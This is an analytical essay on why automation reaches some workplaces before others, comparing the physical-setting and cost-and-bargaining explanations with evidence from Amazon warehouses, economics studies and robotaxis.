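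Real arms can fail far more often than the one in the example. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, tested arms that lift packages off a conveyor for Amazon. Over 2 million picks in test cells, a learned method for adjusting the suction cups' position cut missed picks from 2.23 to 1.80 per cent. Even at the lower rate, an arm making 600 picks an hour would miss one about every five and a half minutes. If every miss needed a two-minute fix, a worker could not keep up with three arms.

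The arms are still useful because many failures don't need a person. If a package stays on the belt or falls back onto it, the arm can try again, and only a package that lands outside the belt needs human help. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) makes a similar distinction for single items. A failed pick that leaves the item undamaged in its container does little harm, but an item on the floor may obstruct other robots, and two items picked together cause errors later in the process. The number of arms per worker therefore depends at least as much on the kind of failure as on the failure rate.

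Suppose a car fails as often as the illustrative arm, once every 100 minutes. At 25 miles an hour, that is about once every 42 miles. Human drivers in the United States are involved in about one reported injury every 1.3 million miles, so to match them, no more than about one in 31,000 of the car's failures could injure someone. A worker who can fix the fault in two minutes could not help if the car had half a second to avoid a cyclist.

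Robotaxis can still ask for help. In 2024 Brooks wrote that remote staff were helping San Francisco's driverless cars every couple of minutes, though it is unclear whether he meant each car or all of them together. A car can operate with frequent help if it recognises its difficulty in time and has somewhere safe to wait. Developers have to make failures that don't meet those conditions extremely rare, whereas a robot arm's owner can mostly tolerate them.

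How much time this saves is a matter of judgement. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, Brooks offers the rule of thumb that a technique needs at least ten years after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9 per cent of the time, and another ten for each further nine of reliability. By this rule, the illustrative arm would be ready after ten years, while a machine that could fail only once in a million attempts would take forty. But the result depends heavily on the starting date. Brooks dates the first wave of self-driving cars to 1987, which would put one failure in a million at about 2027. Counting from the start of Google's project in 2009, driverless cars wouldn't reach one failure in 10,000 until 2029.

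### What comes through the door

The operator of an enclosed workplace often can't control what comes into it. In a kitchen, tomatoes vary in size and ripeness, lettuce tears, and melted cheese sticks to whatever touches it, although McKinsey treated fast-food preparation as predictable. A chain can remove some of this variety before the food arrives by buying frozen patties of one size and chips cut to one length. A machine that lowers those chips into hot oil can treat every basket alike. A machine that builds a burger with fresh toppings has to handle soft, slippery things whose shapes keep changing, so McKinsey's category fits frying much better than burger assembly.

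Warehouses have a similar problem. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon robot that puts goods onto crowded fabric shelves. One building can hold more than a million different products, new ones keep arriving, and their recorded sizes and weights are only approximate. The engineers dealt with this partly by putting a person at the entrance to check each item for damage, hold back those the robot can't take, such as liquids, and feed three robot cells. They designed the system to stow 80 per cent of items.

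Rebuilding a site for one machine can also make the next machine's work harder. Mobile robots carry the shelves around the building, so the shelves have elastic bands across the front to keep the goods from falling out. The bands block the cameras, and the stowing system needs a separate manipulator to pull them aside.

Shipping containers are much easier for machines to handle, because their outsides are standard whatever they hold. Customers may be the hardest part to automate around. By Brooks's account, a major online seller closed its scanless supermarkets after remote staff had spent an hour or more per customer reviewing video to work out what people had taken. Although the seller could choose the building, shelves and cameras, it could not standardise how people shopped.

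The contrast between enclosed workplaces and robotaxis is less clear when a robotaxi is confined to a mapped district, since it also works in a restricted setting. But its developer can't stop a road crew from closing a lane there. The argument that enclosed workplaces are automated first depends on companies being able to change the place where their machines work as well as choose it.

A city could give robotaxis something close to an enclosed workplace. In 2018 Brooks predicted that by 2031 a major city would ban human-driven cars from a sizeable area to reserve it for driverless ones. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, which Brooks wrote in July 2026, reports that no city had considered the idea, except perhaps Singapore. This is good evidence for the premise about ownership, since a warehouse owner can simply decide to automate, while a city would have to persuade everyone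 who drives in the area. Even in an enclosed workplace, though, the owner may need other people to agree. A fast-food chain may need its franchisees to pay for new kitchens, and a terminal operator may have to bargain with a union.

### Stopped machines and the people nearby

Stopping is harmless only if nobody needs the machine to move. Hospitals are enclosed, but Brooks says the robots that carry dirty sheets and dishes there can block nurses rushing a critically ill patient to treatment. He makes a similar complaint about driverless cars that drove into the scene of a fire and stopped, sometimes on top of the hoses. Firefighters could not move the cars or communicate with them. Stopping is therefore harmless for a picking arm in its own cell, but much less so for a robot that shares a corridor.

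A clearer difference is who can help the machines. Brooks co-founded Robust.AI, which makes mobile robots for warehouses and factories, and says it has no remote operators for them. Anyone nearby can take hold of a robot and redirect it. By his count, Waymo uses three separate crews. Passengers can call one, another sends the cars instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers do things like shut a door that a passenger left open. Brooks puts their pay at around $20 a visit. He is comparing his own product with one that competes with it for attention, so his remark that his robots "just work" deserves some caution. Still, a warehouse worker can push a robot aside in seconds, which a passer-by can't do with a car.

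This help adds little expense only while people are on site for other reasons. An operator who fences off an aisle to make it more predictable also keeps out the people who might have cleared a jam. As a site automates more of its work, fewer people are there to help when machines fail, so each machine has to become more reliable. The advantage of an enclosed workplace is therefore greatest for partial automation, and it may shrink as the operator tries to remove the last workers.

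### Moravec's paradox

Some tasks are hard to automate even in a workplace that suits automation. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer play draughts well than to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old, an observation now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have been evolving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people use them without noticing the effort, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. People therefore tend to underestimate the skill needed to take a sock out of a full bin.

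The paradox applies unevenly to warehouse work. In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks (2025) lists planning a route and steering a wheeled robot around moving obstacles as ready for use, and picking up stacked boxes from a heavy, stable base as still on the way. Dexterity at even 10 per cent of the human level is the second-hardest item on his list, after carrying a delivery the last ten metres to someone's home. He attributes the difficulty to physical contact, arguing that the real problem in robotics is deciding what forces to apply and when, rather than specifying motions, as newcomers assume. A robot squeezing a book between two others has to make these decisions continuously, while one carrying a shelf across a level floor makes few of them.

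Brooks expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Hudson and colleagues report that the stowing robot, which has nothing like a human hand, has performed more than 500,000 stows in a working warehouse at human levels of speed and packing density. One machine turns each item to the right angle, a conveyor feeds it between two paddles fitted with belts, and a thin aluminium plank pushes aside the goods already on the shelf. The engineers avoided much of the need for dexterity by building a special workstation, which is far easier when they know where the shelf will stop. An enclosed workplace therefore helps with handling too, though much less than it helps with moving things around.

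### What the view predicts

If the workplace decides the order, the record in each sector should show a particular pattern.

| Sector | Expected pattern | Evidence against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouses | Machines move shelves and boxes well before they pick mixed items, and spread first in buildings designed for them | Machines spread just as readily in buildings that nobody has altered |
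| Ports | Terminals automate early and extensively, because containers are standard and the yard is controlled | Similar terminals differ widely according to wages, owners or unions |
| Restaurants | Machines take over repetitive kitchen tasks before work that involves customers | Machines take over ordering or serving before cooking |
| Robotaxis | Services come later, start in small mapped districts and keep needing remote assistance | Robotaxis spread widely while people still do most of the driving on enclosed sites |

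Comparing robotaxis with driving on enclosed sites is the most useful test of this view, because much of the skill is the same. Forklift drivers work at low speed on private ground, though unlike taxi drivers they also have to lift and place loads. A vehicle that only tows or carries goods across a yard has no passengers and few routes, so on this view it should become driverless well before a taxi does. If it hasn't, the reason may be that replacing the driver costs too much or that the driver's union can prevent it.

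## The view that cost and bargaining decide the order

People can still be doing the work in a yard or kitchen that suits machines well, because they cost less than machines or can refuse to be replaced. On this view, technical ability limits which tasks owners can automate, but they automate only those where a machine saves more than it costs and where workers and regulators let them.

### The payback calculation

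Owners commonly judge a machine by its payback period, the years it needs to save what it cost to buy and install:

payback period = installed cost ÷ (labour saved per year − upkeep per year)

Suppose a hypothetical kitchen machine costs $500,000 installed and $35,000 a year to run and repair. If it saves $135,000 of labour a year, equivalent to three full-time workers at $45,000 each, the net saving is $100,000 a year and the machine pays for itself in five years. In a quieter restaurant it might save half as much labour, but the upkeep would hardly change. The net saving would then be $32,500 a year, and the machine would take about fifteen years to pay for itself, by which time it may have worn out.

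| Case | Installed cost | Labour saved per year | Upkeep per year | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original kitchen | $500,000 | $135,000 | $35,000 | 5 years |
| Half the labour saving | $500,000 | $67,500 | $35,000 | 15.4 years |
| Twice the work, more repairs | $500,000 | $270,000 | $50,000 | 2.3 years |
| Wages 10 per cent higher | $500,000 | $148,500 | $35,000 | 4.4 years |
| Machine designed into a new building | $350,000 | $135,000 | $35,000 | 3.5 years |

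Volume matters most in this example, so machines suit a site that runs day and night better than one that opens for lunch. Wages also matter, especially where the case for automation is weak. A 10 per cent wage rise shortens the payback period by about seven months in the original kitchen and by more than two and a half years in the quiet one. The last row assumes that $150,000 of the original cost went on moving gas pipes, strengthening the floor and closing during the work. An owner who designs the kitchen around the machine avoids most of that cost.

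The simple formula leaves out interest, which lengthens the payback time of slow investments far more than that of fast ones. At 5 per cent annual interest, the original machine takes just under six years to pay for itself, and the one in the quiet restaurant takes about thirty.

The labour saving is also easy to overstate. If a machine frees ten minutes an hour for each of six cooks, the freed time adds up to one cook's work. But the wage bill falls only if the restaurant can manage with five cooks, and it may not be able to if the saved minutes are scattered through the shift. Partial automation often has this problem, because the remaining tasks still need someone there.

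### Which vision tasks are worth automating

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, MIT economists Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) applied a fuller version of this calculation to computer vision, software that interprets images. In the US government's database of occupations, they found 414 tasks in non-farm businesses that such software might do, such as checking products for defects. They asked people who knew each task how accurate a worker has to be. They then estimated the five-year cost of an equally accurate system, including engineering, data and computing, and compared it with what firms pay people for the same work.

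They found that firms would save money by automating tasks that account for 23 per cent of the pay for vision work. Vision work of this kind makes up 1.6 per cent of all pay in US non-farm businesses, so those tasks account for only 0.4 per cent of all pay.

The study's example of a small bakery shows why the share is so low. Five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6 per cent of their time checking ingredients, so a camera system that did this would save roughly $14,000 a year. The study estimates that a typical system costs $1,765,000 to engineer and $242,840 a year to maintain. Maintenance alone costs many times the saving, so the bakery would never recover its investment. On these figures, it would need about 200 bakers to recover the engineering and maintenance costs in five years, even if the data and computing were free.

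The 23 per cent is a rough figure. The engineering cost comes from a single case study, which wasn't a vision project, and about 40 per cent of the tasks need more accuracy than the cost data cover. General-purpose models have also become much better at reading images since 2023, which should reduce the need for custom engineering. Even so, varying the cost assumptions one at a time raised the share to at most 33 per cent. Assuming free data, free computing and a small engineering team raised it to only 49 per cent, because so much of the work is spread thinly over small firms.

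In the same group's follow-up, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that a machine must be as accurate as the worker it replaces. In their model, firms choose how accurate a system to pay for, and people do whatever work it leaves undone. Using a survey of 3,778 workers and experts, they found that individual firms would benefit from automating work that accounts for about 11 per cent of the pay for vision tasks, mostly through partial automation. The fall from 23 to 11 per cent is not a trend, because the method changed.

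Firms stop partway because accuracy gets steeply more expensive. In the equation Svanberg and colleagues used to estimate data needs, halving a system's error rate takes roughly 300 times as many examples. A firm may therefore do best to buy a fairly good system and keep a worker to handle its mistakes. Amazon made a similar choice with its stowing robot.

Neither study covers the cost of robot arms or cranes, so their percentages don't apply to warehouses, ports or restaurants. Their reasoning about scale still applies, probably more strongly, because each additional site needs its own hardware.

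### Higher wages and fewer workers

If cost decides the order of automation, firms should buy more machines when labour becomes more expensive. Minimum wages offer a way to test this because they rise in some states and not in others. *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a 10 per cent increase in the minimum wage raised robot adoption among US manufacturers by roughly 8 per cent. As Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*, the study followed about 240,000 firms from 1992 to 2021 and used customs records to see when each began importing robots. The strongest test compared firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, which share a local economy but have different minimum wages, and found an increase of 8.4 per cent.

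The increase is relative to the usual rate of adoption, so if 100 firms in every 10,000 would have bought robots anyway, about 108 do so after the wage rise. This fits the payback formula, since a modest wage rise changes the decision only for firms that were already close to buying. Lichtenberg also describes studies in Turkey, China and Germany that found more robot use after minimum wages rose, so the result doesn't seem to be specific to the United States.

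An older study looked at jobs instead of machines. Lordan and Neumark (2018), in *People versus machines*, used US survey data from 1980 to 2015 on workers with no more than a high-school education. They scored each occupation for how routine it was:

routine intensity = ln(routine tasks) − ln(manual tasks) − ln(abstract tasks)

Here "manual" means physical work whose sequence is hard to predict, and "abstract" means work that needs high-level thinking. The top third of jobs on this score counted as automatable. A 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage reduced the share of these workers in automatable jobs by 0.31 percentage points, from an average of about 30 per cent. That is a proportional fall of about 1 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent in manufacturing.

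The effects in retail and in services were not statistically significant. Restaurants must fall into one of those categories, so the study gives little support to the common claim that higher minimum wages lead restaurants to install machines. It doesn't rule the claim out either, because both categories are broad and the estimates are imprecise. Lordan and Neumark also note that a firm may instead have its customers do the work, as at a self-service petrol station.

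Of the two US studies, the one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues observed robots but did not measure what happened to jobs. Lordan and Neumark did measure jobs, but because they did not observe machines, some of the losses they counted may have happened because a factory closed or moved abroad. Their score also treats driving as hard to automate, since it rates bus driving as low in routine work and taxi driving as high in manual work, whereas forecasters a few years earlier had expected driving to be automated first.

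Labour can also become scarce because a population ages. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) compared countries' robot use between 1993 and 2014 with changes in the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55. Ageing alone explained about 35 per cent of the differences in robot adoption between countries. In 2014 the United States had 8.4 robots per thousand industrial workers, Japan 13.8, Germany 17.1 and South Korea 19.7. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that the gap between the United States and Germany would have been half as large if the United States had had Germany's demographic trends.

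Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that ageing leads factories to buy robots because they depend on younger and middle-aged people for physical work. When there are fewer of these workers, their labour costs more and machines become worth buying. Robots could instead have changed the age structure, for instance by discouraging immigration. To check for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo also used ageing predicted from birth rates decades earlier, and got similar results. A warehouse that can't fill its night shift has the same reason to buy machines as a factory, but extending the result to warehouses is an inference because the evidence covers industry and not services.

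### Bargaining power can work in both directions

Unions make automation more attractive by raising pay, although they are often treated as an obstacle to it. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) studies jobs that pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere, whether because of bargaining, licensing rules or custom. Economists call the extra pay a rent.

Suppose a worker could earn $20 an hour elsewhere but gets $27 under a union contract, and a machine can do an hour of the work for $24. The employer saves $3 an hour by switching to the machine, but the worker loses $7. Together they are $4 an hour worse off, because the machine costs $24 an hour and replaces labour worth $20 an hour elsewhere.

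Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1980 and 2016 automation in the United States pushed people out of jobs that paid about 35 per cent more than they could have earned elsewhere. They calculate that the resulting inefficiency cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of the productivity gains from automation. This pay premium is hard to observe directly, so they inferred it from signs such as how much pay people lose after a layoff and how rarely they quit, which makes the direction of the result more certain than its size.

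Their model assumes that employers can install any machines they like. But workers who can bargain for high pay can sometimes bargain over machines too, so the jobs employers most want to automate may be the hardest for them to automate. Dock labour contracts, for example, can set both pay and the terms for new equipment. Regulators can also block automation without affecting wages, as California's motor vehicle department can with robotaxis.

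Workers who can veto automation can also agree to it in exchange for payment. If the owner of the kitchen machine agreed to pay $40,000 a year to the people it displaced, the net saving would fall to $60,000 and the payback period would rise from five years to a little over eight. Some machines would still be worth buying on those terms. Bargaining then determines how quickly machines spread and who gets the savings, more than whether they are adopted.

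### Amazon's incentive, and the pace of organisations

The cost of developing a machine matters as well as the cost of installing it. If a new robot costs $100 million to develop, a firm that puts it in ten buildings has to recover $10 million from each, while a firm with a thousand suitable buildings has to recover only $100,000 from each.

Daron Acemoglu told the New York Times in 2025 that "nobody else has the same incentive as Amazon" to work out how to automate, as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Explores Robotics Path That May Sideline 600,000 Jobs*. He added that once Amazon could do it profitably, the methods would spread to others. Amazon's size explains its incentive, but it is less certain that the methods would spread. Amazon may keep its robots to itself, and even if it didn't, a warehouse with forty workers could find them too expensive.

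Outside suppliers can give small firms some of the same advantage by selling one system to many of them. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that if a single system could do each vision task for the whole US economy, it would be worth automating tasks that account for 88 per cent of the pay for vision work, compared with 23 per cent when each firm builds its own. But they doubted that suppliers would get close to this soon, because sites differ, firms guard their data, and salespeople for business software may close only one deal in five.

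A firm may not use a machine that would save it money, because it would have to reorganise around it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will be limited more by human and organisational change than by progress in AI's capabilities. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and name regulation, professional norms, organisational inertia and political opposition among the bottlenecks. One of their examples is resistance to self-driving cars, despite evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet.

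*The missing quadrant* announces a new research organisation and sets out its founders' outlook, so it does not test the argument. The argument is plausible for warehouses and ports, where a new machine can require different shifts, different software and a new maintenance crew. It fits robotaxis less well, because Waymo expanded slowly even though it is a new company organised around its vehicles, with no drivers of its own to retrain.

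### Whether falling costs make this only a delay

The main objection is that cost only delays automation, because machines keep getting cheaper and a task that isn't worth automating today will be worth it eventually. Svanberg and colleagues simulated this for vision work done by individual firms. If the cost of a system halved every year, machines would have the advantage in half of the tasks by 2026. If the cost fell by 10 per cent a year, they would still have the advantage in less than half by 2042. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary of the research, describes a disruptive phase for tasks already worth automating, followed by a slower one that depends on large cost reductions or new business models.

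The objection is largely right about software. It also weakens the claim by Li and colleagues that partial automation is often the long-run outcome. The last few points of accuracy may always cost far more than the first, but a firm compares that cost with wages. If everything becomes cheap enough, automating the last step will be profitable too.

The objection is weaker for physical machines, because steel, building work and repairs don't get cheaper as fast as computing does. Suppose software and sensors make up $150,000 of the $500,000 kitchen machine and become free. The payback period drops to three and a half years in the busy kitchen, but it is still nearly eleven in the quiet one. A union contract also stays in force when cranes get cheaper, although the employer then has more money to offer for a new contract.

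Cost can determine which work machines take over first if it delays automating some tasks for long enough. If one task becomes worth automating in 2020 and another in 2040, cost has determined their order even if machines end up doing both.

### What the view predicts

If cost and bargaining matter more than physical conditions, the same machine should spread at different speeds through sites that are physically alike. It should appear earlier in countries with high wages or ageing workforces, in large firms and in new buildings. Two container terminals with the same layout and boxes should automate at different speeds if one pays its crane drivers three times as much, or if only one has a union that can refuse automated cranes. Robotaxis should be slower to reach cities where drivers earn little, even if the streets are easy to drive.

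A machine that spread about equally fast where wages are high and where they are low would be evidence against the view. So would one that owners left unused for years even though it was clearly profitable and nobody was blocking it. The second case is hard to establish because anyone defending the view can suggest a hidden cost after the fact. A fair test needs prices and wages that were known when the owners made their decisions.

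## Warehouses: machines move the goods, people still handle many of them

In the most automated warehouses, machines do most of the carrying, but people still put most individual items on the shelves and take them off. Amazon is the best-documented example because its robot fleet is so large and its engineers publish papers about their machines. It is also unusual, because few firms ship enough goods to pay for so much equipment.

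### Receiving and stowing

Getting goods onto the shelves is still mostly manual work. In August 2026 the trade publication Supply Chain Dive described a tour of Amazon's site in Kent, Washington, which opened in 2016, has about 3,500 workers and can handle a million items a day. People there unload trucks onto a conveyor belt. At workstations, other workers take the goods out of plastic boxes called totes and put them into the compartments of a tall shelving unit called a pod, a step warehouse staff call stowing.

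Each pod holds a mixture of unrelated goods, such as a novel beside a bag of socks. Hudson and colleagues, the Amazon engineers who built the stowing robot with the aluminium plank, explain that mixing goods saves space and makes each item quicker to reach. If copies of the novel are in forty different pods, one of them is probably close to a free worker. The software records what each compartment contains, so nobody has to search for the book.

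Amazon's workers stow items by hand more than 14 billion times a year. The robot had stowed about 500,000 items by May 2025, a number that the workers together stow in about nineteen minutes.

### Bringing the shelf to the worker

Pickers in a conventional warehouse have to walk from shelf to shelf. In 2012 Amazon paid $775 million for Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts company whose robots bring the shelves to the picker instead. In *Amazon’s huge fulfillment center in Shakopee is teeming with robots*, Ramstad describes the current version of the system at a site in Minnesota, where thousands of shelving pods, each about seven feet tall, fill four floors. A robot called Hercules drives underneath a pod, lifts it slightly off the ground and carries it to a workstation. At the Kent site, a projector lights up the part of the pod that holds the item, and the worker takes the item out and puts it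 in a tote. The robot then takes the pod away, and another robot brings the next one.

The robots can do this without recognising much. They drive over a grid of markers on the floor, which they use to track their position. According to *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon's robotics division, each robot can only go forward by some number of grid positions, turn, load, unload or wait.

A fence keeps people out, so the main unexpected problems are breakdowns and items that fall off the pods. *As Robots Take Over Warehousing, Workers Pushed to Adapt* (O'Brien, 2019) describes a worker in Connecticut whose job was to go inside the fence to pick up fallen toys and clear robot traffic jams. She wore a belt that made the nearest robots stop and the others slow down or change route. Kent also has staff who do this job.

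One robot can easily find the shortest route across an empty floor, but managing traffic is harder because hundreds of robots share each floor. Two may need the same grid position at the same moment, or meet head-on in a lane with pods on both sides and wait for each other indefinitely.

Engineers have long used search to plan routes that keep robots from colliding. In prioritised planning, the software plans for one robot at a time, and each new route must avoid the positions earlier robots will occupy at each moment. This is quick, but a robot planned late may get a long detour or no route. In conflict-based search, the software first gives every robot its ideal route and looks for a collision. It then tries two revised plans, each barring one of the two robots from that position at that moment, and repeats this until it finds a plan without collisions. This produces better plans, but in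 heavy traffic the number of plans to check can grow very quickly.

*DeepFleet* describes search methods like these as the most successful until recently, although they struggle with the way real robots move. As an alternative, Amazon trained four models on records of its fleet to predict what robots will do next, and tested them on seven warehouse floors left out of the training data. The best one used only information about what was near each robot, including its 30 nearest neighbours, and was trained on about 5 million hours of robot movement.

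One test measured how well the models predicted delays. If a trip takes 40 seconds but would take 30 on an empty floor, the robot has lost 25 per cent of its time to congestion. The best model's estimate of this share over the next minute of traffic was off by 3.4 per cent. A model almost nine times as large, which took the whole floor as input, was off by 9.6 per cent.

Amazon hopes to use such predictions to prevent jams. But it already had hundreds of thousands of robots at work when the paper appeared, so learned traffic prediction can't have made the fleet possible.

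### Packing, sorting and loading

After picking, conveyors take the totes to packing stations. One machine at Kent measures each item and wraps it in just enough material, which requires accurate sensors but apparently no learning. People pack the orders with several items. Software recommends which box to use, and an automatic dispenser supplies the tape.

A finished package is much easier for a robot to handle than the goods inside, because it has a label and usually a flat surface to grip. Amazon's Robin arm lifts packages off a conveyor and sets each one on a small mobile robot. The mobile robot drives to the chute for the package's destination and drops the package in with a conveyor on its back. O'Brien saw mobile robots like these working a regular shift in Arizona in 2019. Another arm, Cardinal, takes packages from a pile, reads their labels and places them in carts. Amazon says it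 can lift up to 50 pounds.

Robin depends on machine learning and is in heavy use. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023) reported in *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* that the fleet handled up to 6 million packages a day and had handled more than 2 billion in total. Even at the maximum rate, 2 billion packages would take 333 days, so the arms must have been in routine use by autumn 2022.

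Mohammed Khan, a manager at Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, estimates that one Robin robotic arm does the work of two to seven people sorting by hand (Stenlund, 2026, *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv*). The range is wide, and it comes from the company that built the arm. People at Tracy still deal with damaged goods, wrong labels and stoppages.

The last step, loading the trucks, is also manual. At Amazon's site in Wilmington, Delaware, a robot takes a container of packages to the dock door and a person loads them onto the truck, according to WHYY's *Why Amazon is doubling down on robots*. People load the trucks at Tracy too, because somebody has to fit the packages together to fill the trailer. The task is rather like stowing with bigger objects, and Amazon is looking into automating it.

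### How a picking arm sees and grips

Sparrow, one of Amazon's older arms, lifts loose items with suction cups. A cup holds only if it seals against the surface, so much of the difficulty is choosing where to put it. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* describes how to choose the spot for an arm with several cups. Cameras supply a colour image and the distance to each point in it, and software identifies which parts of the image belong to each item. A neural network then estimates each possible pick's chance of success.

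*Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) describes a similar method for Robin's packages. The software ranks possible picks by their estimated chance of success, then checks the best ones for collisions. The ranking was learned from the results of real picks in working warehouses, and it did better than the earlier rules that engineers had written by hand.

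Robotic picking long lacked the kind of training data that cars collect as people drive them. Warehouse arms have partly made up for this by collecting their own data as they work, but an arm can only do this once it is good enough to be worth running. This may help explain why picking systems that learn from data reached large-scale use so late.

### How Vulcan uses touch

Suction can damage goods, for instance by folding back a book's cover or pulling a box apart. On a crowded shelf, an arm also has to know how hard it is pushing. Amazon's newer system, Vulcan, is designed to sense this. Its stowing robot, the one Hudson and colleagues built, works in four stages:

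1. Four pairs of cameras photograph the pod. Learned models estimate the shape and position of the goods behind the elastic bands.
2. Software estimates how much room the robot could make in each compartment. It then matches one of up to 32 waiting items to one of up to 52 compartments.
3. Once the bands are open, the robot pushes the goods together with its plank, while a sensor at the base of the plank measures the force.
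4. If the gap is wide enough, the robot inserts the item. If it isn't, the item goes back to wait for another compartment.

The robot needs touch because a camera can't show how far a bag of clothes will compress. Using vision alone, it underestimated the available space by 36 millimetres on average. In compartments where it had already pushed the goods and sensed how they moved, the average error was almost zero. Single estimates still weren't very reliable, because they remained nearly as scattered, with a standard deviation of 34 millimetres instead of 40.

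Human observers checked the results of 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse:

| Type of attempt | Number | Succeeded | Item kept for another try | Dropped, damaged or badly placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into space already free | about 80,000 | 90.7% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| After pushing goods aside | about 20,000 | 66.7% | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| All | 100,000 | 85.9% | 9.3% | 4.8% |

In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, about 8 per cent fewer than the 243 that people stowed on the same floor. The robots' designers had aimed for 300. That target looks attainable, because a learned model that accounted for the risk of each stow raised the rate from about 308 to 326 an hour in a separate trial at one workstation.

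In about 3.8 per cent of attempts, something fell on the floor. At 224 successful stows an hour, that is roughly ten fallen items per robot per hour. This is tolerable, at least during development, because somebody can pick the items up later. Damage, which occurred in 0.24 per cent of attempts, matters more, since Hudson and colleagues say the system would not be commercially viable if it damaged goods more than very rarely.

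The robot also has to do only part of the job. People are fast with small items at a comfortable height, but slow when they have to crouch or climb a step ladder. The engineers estimated that if robots filled only the top rows, people would stow 4.5 per cent faster overall and wouldn't need ladders. Fortune (2025) reported that Vulcan, which can pick as well as stow, was active in only a couple of facilities, where it handled the top and bottom shelves and people handled the rest.

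### Why mixed, soft and tightly packed goods are hard

In 2015 Amazon began an annual contest in which teams built robots to pick household goods from shelves. *Design and Development of an automated Robotic Pick & Stow System* (2017), a paper by entrants, described matching a human picker as "still far too challenging". The contests used only tens of different items, compared with more than a million in a working warehouse.

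Soft goods are hard for robots to handle because they change shape and give little resistance. In one failure that Hudson and colleagues describe, a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of the compartment, bent downwards and slid to the floor. The force was too slight for the robot to detect. Items less than about two millimetres thick cause a similar problem because the gripper flexes by about as much, so the robot can't detect whether it has released them.

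When goods are packed tightly, a small error affects the neighbouring items too. When the plank pushes a row of items, a half-hidden plastic pack can jam the whole row. When a book goes in, its pages can hit the next item and fold backwards, even if the two overlap only slightly.

In *No Guarantee Jobs Will Remain In Amazon's Robot Rollout*, Aaron Parness, a director at Amazon Robotics, gave Church more examples of items that robots handle badly. Robots have squeezed yoghurt pouches too hard, and when one picked a bottle of shampoo, ten others fell out. Tennis balls and shiny black plastic bags were also difficult, the bags probably because depth cameras work poorly on dark, reflective surfaces. Parness said that human hands are still far more densely covered with sensors than robots are, and that people are far better at using the information.

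Picking is probably harder to automate than stowing in one respect, because the robot has less choice of what to handle. A stowing robot with 32 items and 52 compartments can choose from more than 1,600 pairings and leave the awkward ones for later. A picking robot must fetch the item a customer ordered. The software can look for a copy that is easier to reach, but it can't substitute a different product.

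### The order in which the machines arrived

Amazon began using machines for different warehouse steps at very different times. The dates here are the earliest the evidence supports, but some machines may have started sooner.

| Step | Machine | Uses machine learning? | In routine use by | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unloading | Conveyor belts | No | 2016 | Empty the truck |
| Stowing | Vulcan | Yes | 2025, in a couple of buildings | Most of the stowing |
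| Moving shelves | Hercules and its predecessors | Not at first | 2014 | Clear jams and fallen items |
| Picking single items | Vulcan | Yes | 2025, in a couple of buildings | Most of the picking |
| Packing | Wrapping machines | Apparently not | 2026 | Pack orders with several items |
| Sorting packages | Small mobile robots | Not at first | 2019 | Clear jams |
| Lifting packages | Robin | Yes | 2022 | Handle damaged or mislabelled packages |
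| Loading | None in general use | – | – | Fill the truck |

Machines first moved standard shelves, then handled closed packages, and only later a small share of the loose goods. The earliest work needed little or no machine learning.

The size of Amazon's fleet therefore mostly reflects robots that carry goods. Amazon had 15,000 wheeled robots in 2014, about 100,000 in 2018 and more than 200,000 at the end of 2019, according to O'Brien. It deployed its millionth robot in June 2025, and Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, loosely estimates the fleet at well over a million and perhaps 1.5 million. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the early ones count only wheeled robots and the later ones seem to cover every kind.

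Two other figures can make warehouses sound more automated than they are. Fortune (2024) reported that more than 75 per cent of Amazon's orders started in a facility with robots, and Church writes that robots assisted with 75 per cent of the items delivered in 2024. An item would count toward both figures even if a robot only carried its shelf across the building and people stowed, picked and packed it.

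### New sites and a cancelled arm

Amazon has generally put its newest robots into new buildings. When it opened a warehouse in DuPont, Washington, its operations chief Mike Roth told Northwest News Network (2015) that each wave of new warehouses made more use of robots, but he doubted that they would take over completely.

Amazon's site in Shreveport, Louisiana, which the company presented in 2024 as its most advanced, has many of its latest machines. They include Proteus, which Amazon calls its first fully autonomous mobile robot. According to internal documents obtained by the New York Times and described in Particle.news' *Leaked Documents Outline Amazon Push to Automate 75% of Operations*, Shreveport needs about 25 per cent fewer staff, and Amazon plans to copy the design at roughly 40 sites. Amazon called the leaked material incomplete.

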